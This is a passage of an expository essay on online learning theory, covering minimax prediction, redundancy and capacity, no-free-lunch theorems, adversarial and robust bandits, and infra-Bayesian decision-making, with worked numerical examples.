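The least favourable prior doesn't determine the predictor's best strategy. All strategies do equally well against a fair coin, but always guessing 0 has a regret of 1,000 if the opponent plays all ones. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a method due to Chung that achieves the minimum worst-case regret. In each round, the predictor imagines coin tosses for all the later rounds, works out how likely each bit is to have the majority among the 999 other rounds, and guesses each bit with that probability. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) points out that the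 predictor can instead simulate just one set of later tosses per round and guess whichever bit then has the majority among the 999. The predictor's expected regret is then 12.6 on every sequence.

If there have been 20 more ones than zeros after 100 rounds, this predictor guesses 1 with probability 75 per cent. With the same lead after 900 rounds, the probability is 98 per cent, because the remaining rounds are unlikely to reverse the lead. Hedge with its fixed learning rate would guess 1 with probability 82 per cent in both cases.

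### Redundancy and capacity

Log loss is unbounded, so it requires a separate theorem. In that theorem, the opponent chooses a hypothesis from a class and draws the data from that hypothesis. The predictor's expected regret against the hypothesis is its redundancy, the average number of extra bits it would need to describe the data.

Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko independently proved the redundancy–capacity theorem in the 1970s. They showed that the lowest redundancy a predictor can guarantee equals the highest mutual information that any prior on the class produces. Mutual information is the average number of bits the data reveal about which hypothesis is true. Its maximum is the capacity of a noisy channel whose sender picks a hypothesis and whose receiver sees the data.

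For one toss of a coin with bias 1/4 or 3/4, the least favourable prior gives the two biases equal weight. The mixture forecasts 1/2 and loses one bit, while a forecast using the true bias loses 0.81 bits on average, so the redundancy is 0.19 bits. Over more tosses, the total redundancy rises towards one bit, the information needed to identify which coin the opponent chose.

Unlike in the game with yes-or-no guesses, the least favourable prior here determines the forecasts. The Bayesian mixture with that prior is the unique minimax predictor. Shtarkov's predictor solves a harder problem because it is compared with the hypothesis that best fits the observed data, not the one that generated them.

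### Thompson sampling against an opponent

In 2016, Nick Gravin, Yuval Peres and Balasubramanian Sivan worked out the exact equilibrium of a game with three experts in which later rounds count for less. According to Terenin and Negrea, the learner's best strategy is to follow each expert with the probability that it will turn out best if the opponent keeps playing its own best strategy. This is Thompson sampling with a least favourable prior over the opponent's moves. But the opponent's best moves depend on one another across rounds, which makes the calculation intractable in more general games.

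Terenin and Negrea use simpler priors. In each round, their learner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw every expert's rewards for the rest of the game from the prior, given what has happened so far.
2. Add them to the rewards each expert has already earned.
3. Follow the expert with the highest total.

With a fair coin as the prior, this is Chung's method for two experts, except that the learner also draws the current bit.

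The regret of this method is the sum of its prior regret and its excess regret. The prior regret is the regret the learner would expect if the opponent drew its moves from the prior, and the excess regret is whatever the actual opponent adds to that.

Terenin and Negrea keep the prior regret low by choosing a prior under which all experts have the same expected reward in every round, whatever has happened before. Every learner then has the same expected reward, and so the same prior regret. If the prior uses only moves the real opponent could make, no learner can guarantee a regret lower than this. A proof of a lower bound on regret can therefore supply the prior for a learner whose regret comes close to that bound.

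For N experts with rewards between −1 and 1, Terenin and Negrea draw each reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Normal draws are easier to analyse than coin tosses, though some fall outside the permitted range. Over T rounds, the prior regret is at most σ√(2T ln N) and the excess regret is at most (2/σ)√(2T ln N). Both grow at the best possible rate. Terenin and Negrea put the total at 2√(T ln N), but this seems to be a slip, because the smallest possible sum of the two bounds is 4√(T ln N), reached at σ = √2. For two experts and 1,000 rounds, that minimum comes to about 53 errors, well above Hedge's 18.6.

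The approach is more useful when there are infinitely many experts. In one such case, every point between 0 and 1 is an expert, as when a seller chooses a price. In each round the opponent picks a reward curve that stays between −β and β and has a slope of at most λ. The prior is now a Gaussian process, which generates random curves. The correlation between a curve's values at two points falls exponentially with the distance between them. Terenin and Negrea prove that the regret is at most of order β√(T ln(1 + λ)). Raising the maximum slope from 10 to 1,000 increases this bound by a factor of only 1.7. They expect that no learner can improve on this rate, but give only an informal argument. In every round the learner has to find the peak of a random curve, which existing Bayesian optimization software can do approximately.

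### No free lunch

The fair coin gives each of the 2^1,000 possible sequences the same probability. This uniform prior is also the assumption behind the "no free lunch" theorems, which critics cite against any general-purpose learning method.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. A learner sees the correct labels, 0 or 1, for some items in a finite collection and has to label the rest. If all possible labellings are equally likely, the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. Every learner, even one that prefers simple labellings, gets half of the remaining items wrong on average.

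This average hides large differences between problems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. Any method has an error rate of 50 per cent when averaged over all such functions, but neural networks and a learner restricted to simple functions both beat chance on the simpler ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors with one entry for each possible target function, so a learner does well if it puts its weight on the functions it is likely to encounter.

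Lattimore and Hutter reject the uniform prior because it rules out learning from experience. Under it, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They replace it with the universal prior and prove that some learner beats chance when only a fixed number of labels are missing from a large enough collection. If all the labels seen so far are 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest, and with any other set of labels it can at least match chance. Predicting 1 works because the all-ones labelling keeps at least a fixed probability however large the collection is, while the probability of any labelling that differs from it only on the missing items tends to zero.

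They call this result "extremely weak" and prove a more useful one for a learner that adopts the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the correct labelling takes K bits to describe and the learner sees a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of n items, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/(θn). If the labelling takes 500 bits and the learner sees 50,000 of a million items, this limit is 2 per cent, though the constants in the full bound could double it.

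An opponent who chooses the examples can still defeat this learner. In Lattimore and Hutter's illustration, the correct label for each four-bit string is its first bit. If the opponent reveals only the labels of the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest hypothesis is probably "always 0", and the learner gets the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples at random makes this very unlikely.

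### Simple inputs can be the slowest

A simplicity prior makes prediction easier but can make other tasks, such as sorting, harder. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, separating the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorting each group the same way. It takes on the order of n log n steps on a list of n items in random order. Basic versions take on the order of n² steps if the list is already sorted, because every split leaves one group almost empty. A simplicity prior gives sorted lists a lot of weight because they have short descriptions.

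Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, prove that this happens to every algorithm that always finishes. If an input x has probability proportional to 2^−K(x), the algorithm's average running time on inputs of a given length is at least a constant fraction of its worst-case time T(n). The proof is short:

1. For each length n, run the algorithm on all inputs of that length and find the slowest. If several tie, take the first.
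2. Define a distribution P that moves all the weight the universal distribution gives to inputs of length n onto this one input.
3. A program can approximate P from below, so by dominance the universal distribution gives every input at least 1/c times its probability under P, for some constant c.
4. The slowest input therefore has at least 1/c of the total weight for its length, and the average running time is at least T(n)/c.

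As in Putnam's argument, the algorithm's own code gives a short description of the input it handles worst. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) credit Levin with the first proof that a single distribution can make average-case problems as hard as worst-case ones.

The constant c grows exponentially with the length of the program describing P. If that program takes 100 bits, then under the theorem the average could be about 10^30 times smaller than the worst case. If Quicksort's slow lists can be described in 20 bits, they would dominate the average only for lists of more than about 26 million items. Programmers can also avoid the problem by having Quicksort pick its splitting item at random, so no particular list is reliably slow.

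Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, apply the same argument to searching for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time. The universal prior allows some methods to beat others, but the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of points, partly because a simple function can be hard to search. With a million points, a function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else takes only about 20 more bits to describe, but finding that point takes half a million tries on average, since each failed try rules out just one location. Predicting a simple sequence is easier because every serious mistake rules out a substantial share of the prior.

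Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, study a version of the universal prior that limits how long a description may take to unpack. They consider problems that are easy on average under every distribution a fast program can sample from. If a plausible but unproven assumption about computational hardness holds, such a problem can be slow to solve only on inputs whose shortest description is much shorter than any that a fast program could unpack. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a later version of this result that needs no unproven assumption.

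### The price of favouring simplicity

For prediction, a simplicity prior is generally not the least favourable one. One such prior, for the earlier experts "always 0" and "always 1", gives half its weight to the fair coin, a quarter to the two constant sequences and a quarter to the two alternating ones. If the data come from this prior, then over 1,000 rounds a Bayesian makes one error on average on any of the four patterns, while each expert makes 500 errors on an alternating sequence. The expected regret is about −118, compared with +12.6 for the fair coin alone. To force high regret, an opponent must avoid patterns that the predictor can learn and that neither expert can.

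Under log loss, the extra regret on complex data can be much larger than the reduction on simple data. The table shows a mixture's regret, in bits, for a class of 1,024 hypotheses, each predicting a different sequence with certainty. In the middle column, the opponent draws a hypothesis with probabilities equal to the mixture's weights. In the last column, it picks the hypothesis with the lowest weight.

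| Weight of the i-th hypothesis | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/(i(i + 1)) | 3 | 20 |
| 2^−i | 2 | 1,024 |

Equal weights are the least favourable prior here and also give the best worst-case guarantee. The prior in the second row saves seven bits on average but risks ten more in the worst case, which seems reasonable if simple hypotheses are at all more common. The steeper prior in the last row saves only one further bit on average, and an opponent can make it lose far more.

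In a long game of yes-or-no guesses, favouring simple sequences raises the error rate on other sequences very little. Rakhlin and Sridharan present a general result of Cover's in which the predictor sets a target error rate for every sequence in advance. A randomized predictor can meet all the targets if they average at least 1/2 over all sequences and changing one bit of an n-bit sequence never changes its target by more than 1/n.

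At most 2^100 sequences of a million bits can be described in 100 bits or fewer. If we call these sequences simple, we can set the target error rate for any million-bit sequence to the fraction of bits in which it differs from the nearest simple one, plus a constant that brings the average over all million-bit sequences up to 1/2. A constant of 0.6 percentage points is enough. The predictor then gets at most 0.6 per cent of its guesses wrong on every simple sequence. If the simple sequences include all zeros and all ones, every sequence matches at least one of those two in at least half its bits, so the expected error rate is at most 50.6 per cent on any sequence an opponent fixes in advance.

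## A bandit whose payouts an opponent may set within limits

Hedge updates its weights using every expert's loss in every round. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one of N options, called arms, in each round and sees only that arm's reward. It can learn about an arm only by choosing it, and it earns less reward whenever it chooses a poor one.

In the stochastic version, each of the N arms has a fixed distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) summarizes the standard results. An agent can give each arm an optimistic estimate, equal to its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks each time that arm is pulled, and then pull the arm with the highest estimate. Over T rounds, the agent's regret against the best arm is of order √(NT log T), and no agent can guarantee a better order than √(NT).

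In the adversarial version, an opponent sets all the rewards anew in each round, without seeing the agent's random draw in advance. Regret now compares the agent with the best fixed arm in hindsight. The standard method, EXP3, adapts Hedge to estimated losses:

1. Draw an arm with probability proportional to its weight, pull it and observe the loss.
2. Divide that loss by the arm's probability, and count every other arm's loss as 0.
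3. Update the weights as Hedge would if these estimates were the true losses.

If the agent pulls an arm that it had a 10 per cent chance of choosing and the loss is 0.5, the estimated loss is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when the agent pulls another arm. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, so ηT/8 in Hedge's bound becomes ηNT/2. With the best learning rate, the expected regret is at most √(2TN ln N). For two arms and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 53, compared with 18.6 for Hedge.

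The bound is useless if there are infinitely many arms. Kosoy's example is a program that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. The possible timings form a continuum, traffic varies unpredictably from day to day, and a small change in timing may have a large effect. The stochastic version doesn't fit this problem, and the adversarial version offers no good guarantee.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

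Kosoy's solution is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the environment and let an opponent choose the rest. In a small version of the traffic problem, the residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, so the agent can learn it, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the expected total, and the opponent chooses the split. A guarantee against this opponent holds whatever determines the split, even if no real opponent controls the traffic.

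This approach makes the hypotheses less specific so that one of them can be true, whereas SafeBayes handles false hypotheses by giving the data less weight. Less specific hypotheses also ease the grain-of-truth problem, because an agent can describe some features of another player's behaviour without having that player's whole strategy in its hypothesis class.

A vague hypothesis corresponds to a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. Kosoy illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn is a chosen colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally, but value both less for the urn with the unknown mix.

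No single probability explains this. If the probability of red in the unknown urn is q, the two bets on that urn are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100, so the bets can't both be worth less than $50. But if a person considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 possible and values a bet by its worst case, both bets are worth $40.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this rule, called maximin expected utility, in 1989 and derived it from axioms about preferences. It selects the action whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Requiring the set to be convex does not change any decision, because the average of two distributions never gives an action a lower expected utility than both of them do.

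Unlike a Bayesian, someone who follows this rule can benefit from randomizing. Tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on gives an expected payout of $50 whatever the urn contains, while either bet alone guarantees an expected payout of only $40.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to extend this kind of reasoning to agents that learn over time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes and implements a version for problems with finitely many outcomes.

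Its basic object is an affine measure, which consists of a probability measure μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the total reward that a plan earns in each history, the affine measure gives the plan the value

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

The agent's belief is a set of affine measures. A plan's lower expectation is its smallest value under any measure in the set, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. The agent averages hypotheses as a Bayesian would if it has grounds for assigning them probabilities. When it has no such grounds, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, it puts all the hypotheses in the set without weights.

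The scale and offset prevent the agent from abandoning its plans when it learns something. Suppose a light turns green or red with equal probability, and the agent assigns no probabilities to two hypotheses, A and B. If the light is red, the game ends and pays 0 under A and 1 under B. If it is green, the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 under A and 0 under B.

Before the light comes on, a plan to gamble on green is worth 0.5 under either hypothesis. A plan to take the sure payment is worth 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B. The gamble has the better worst case, so the agent plans to gamble. But if the light turns green and the agent ignores the red branch, the gamble's worst case is 0, so the agent now prefers the sure 0.4.

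The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal as follows:

1. Multiply each measure's scale by the probability it gave to the observation, and condition μ on the observation.
2. Add to the offset what the measure expected to earn in the branches that the observation has ruled out.
3. Shift and rescale all the measures together so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0, and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

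After a green light, both hypotheses have a scale of 1/2, and the offset is 0 for A and 1/2 for B. Before step 3, the gamble is therefore still worth 0.5 under both, and the sure payment is still worth 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B. Step 3 doesn't change which plan is better, so the agent gambles as planned.

An agent that considers only the worst case from now on can keep making plans that it later rejects, which is why the update also counts money the agent would have received if the light had been red. With a single measure this problem doesn't arise, because the offset raises the value of every choice equally and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. In four two-armed bandits, Aryal and colleagues' program with a single measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

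### Payouts from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8

Aryal and colleagues apply the method to a bandit with two arms that each pay either 1 or 0. Before each round, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of paying 1, which must stay between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second.

The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior. If it is certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls the first arm, and if they are actually 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per round by the same measure.

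Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted chances would also choose the second arm. The example therefore shows that the limits alone don't determine a Bayesian's choice, not that a reasonable prior would lead to a bad one.

The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second arm however well the first one pays. Aryal and colleagues defend this by pointing out that an opponent could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout whenever the agent pulls it. But EXP3 can also cope with such an opponent, because the lower payouts affect its choices. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected reward is at most 53 below that of the best fixed arm, so it guarantees at least 347, compared with 400 for the infra-Bayesian agent. If the chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4, EXP3 earns at least 647, while the infra-Bayesian agent earns 400.

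### Regret against a guaranteed value

In that example, the agent knows the limits in advance. In a robust bandit, it has to learn them. Kosoy and Pathak define the game as follows. The agent knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. The opponent secretly picks one of them as the true hypothesis, and then in each round:

1. The agent pulls an arm.
2. The opponent picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
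3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome in a known way.

An arm's guaranteed value is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows. Let V be the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is TV minus the agent's expected total reward.

This is a weaker standard than regret against the best arm in hindsight. With the payout ranges above, V is 0.4, so an agent that always pulls the second arm never has positive regret by this standard. But if the first arm's chance of paying out is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4 for 1,000 rounds, the same agent's regret against the best arm in hindsight is 300.

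Regret against the guaranteed value is a weaker standard than regret against the best action in hindsight, so it allows guarantees in more problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems with many steps per episode where regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This lower bound does not apply to regret against the guaranteed value. The weaker standard can also account for an opponent's reactions, such as retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if each arm is a strategy for a whole episode.

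An agent can have low regret without identifying the true hypothesis. Suppose an alternative hypothesis swaps the two arms' payout ranges. If both arms pay 1 with probability 0.5 on every pull, the agent can never tell which hypothesis is true, but it still earns more on average than the guaranteed 0.4.

### How fast an agent can learn the limits

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves a regret bound for hypotheses that impose linear equations on the expected outcome, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema equal this total". The algorithm works as follows:

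1. Keep a set of hypotheses that are still plausible.
2. Find the one with the highest guaranteed value, and keep pulling the arm that is best under it.
3. Once the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, remove the hypotheses it contradicts and return to step 2.

If the average outcome fits the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least V if the true hypothesis is still in the set. If it doesn't fit, the agent gains evidence against the optimistic hypothesis. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on the number of arms, but it grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. It also grows if the outcomes allowed by the equations only touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then greatly change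 the guaranteed value.

Replacing the equations with inequalities can make learning much slower. Kosoy gives a family of problems that approaches this case, and its minimum regret grows almost in proportion to T when there are many dimensions. With 21 dimensions, it grows at least as fast as T^0.9. Kosoy adds that hypotheses setting a lower or upper limit on an arm's expected reward often cause similar difficulties. EXP3 still works if there are only a few arms, because its reward can't fall far below that of the arm with the highest guaranteed value.

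Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems. Their method forecasts outcomes with a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. A hypothesis's wealth acts as its posterior weight, and it bets against the market when the forecast lies outside its credal set. The market sets its forecasts so that betting never changes the total wealth. If the forecasts kept straying from the true hypothesis's credal set, that hypothesis would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. For 1,000 hypotheses, the total forecasting error, measured by squared Hellinger distance, is at most 12.2 with probability 99 per cent, however long the game lasts. They note that this is close to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating.

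Accurate forecasts in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose that under the true hypothesis an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with this hypothesis even if the arm always pays 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when rewards fall short of the forecasts.

For Kosoy's linear class, the new regret bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than to its square. For robust reinforcement learning in episodes, where actions affect later states, the new bound grows as √T, while the previous best grew as T^(2/3). But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

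In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a learner that runs in polynomial time for a special case of the linear class. In this case, the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and the choice of arm may shift the equations but not change how they combine the parts of the outcome. The learner represents the average outcomes it considers possible as an ellipsoid, which it enlarges when an arm's average outcome falls outside. This can happen only about log T times.

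Their first learner pulled each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order T^(2/3). Working from their notes, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, up to logarithmic factors, with a learner that moves on as soon as the average outcome is far enough outside the ellipsoid. No learner can achieve a better order, because ordinary stochastic bandits with linear rewards are a special case.

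Slight generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also solve many problems widely believed to have no fast method. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, which is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list, if the arms form a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, or if the choice of arm can change how the equations combine the parts of the outcome. In all three cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. In the first two, a method for finding that arm could also be used to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

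Learning can be computationally hard even if finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k people, and its best arm is to name that group. The opponent always shows the agent the same network of acquaintances. If the network contains a group of k people who all know one another, it is consistent with that group's hypothesis. The agent must therefore find such a group to keep its regret low, which is NP-hard.

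### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues also tested an infra-Bayesian agent that learns. One of two arms, chosen at random, pays 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with games of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of that loss on each pull of the trap.

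All the agents started out treating each arm as equally likely to pay better. The Bayesians also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had none and prepared for the worse case. The greedy Bayesian always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling. The table gives the percentage of runs with a catastrophe and the expected regret relative to an agent that knows the true world.

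| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophes | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
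| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent greatly outperformed Bayesians that gave risky worlds a prior probability of only 1 per cent. But its results were identical to those of the greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, because both stop pulling the better-paying arm once they can tell which arm that is.

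The Bayesian doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. In a risky world, the better-paying arm has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 10 per pull, and otherwise earns only 0.4 more than the other arm. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm pays better therefore avoids that arm whenever it assigns a probability above 4 per cent to a risky world. The misspecified prior assigned 1 per cent, which is below this threshold, in an experiment where 99 per cent of worlds were risky.

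In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. Avoiding rare catastrophes doesn't make up for this difference on average. Even if the Bayesian had the maximum regret of 960 in every risky world, those worlds would add only 9.6 to its average, because they make up 1 per cent of the total.

### Pessimism and the choice of set

Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class also takes advantage of friendly environments. This is in reply to the objection that maximin agents are too pessimistic, since most environments aren't trying to harm them. A low-regret agent is pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open. When several hypotheses are consistent with the environment, its average reward will be close to or above the highest value that any of them guarantees. For example, if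 the class in the payout example also includes the hypothesis that the first arm always pays 1 with probability 0.7, and that hypothesis is true, the agent will eventually earn about 0.7 per round.

The reply doesn't apply to the agent in the trap bandit, because its credal set covers safe and risky worlds together and so guarantees only 0.3 per round. A learner that treated them as separate hypotheses could pull the better-paying arm until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, the catastrophe would take 100 pulls on average, and the learner's regret would be about 960, however long the game. In a safe world, always avoiding that arm adds 0.4 regret per round, so if both worlds are possible, experimenting has lower worst-case regret than avoidance in games of more than about 2,400 rounds. This works only because the agent can continue after a catastrophe, which it couldn't do if the trap's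 effects were irreversible.

Another objection is that choosing a credal set is as much of an assumption as choosing a prior. In the payout example, raising the first arm's lower limit from 0.3 to 0.41 would reverse the agent's decision. If the second arm's chance of paying out could really fall to 0.1, the agent would keep pulling it without the 0.4 guarantee. If the limits were 0 and 1 for both arms, neither would guarantee anything, so the maximin rule would give no reason to prefer either.

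A credal set requires less knowledge than a prior, because one has to know only the limits, not how likely each possibility within them is. But someone must still decide which uncertainties get probabilities. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent probabilities for which arm pays better but none for whether the world is risky, and this choice explains both its low regret in risky worlds and its high regret in safe ones. The theory also influences the choice of set, since Kosoy's regret bound requires a set defined by equations, while people may know only a range.
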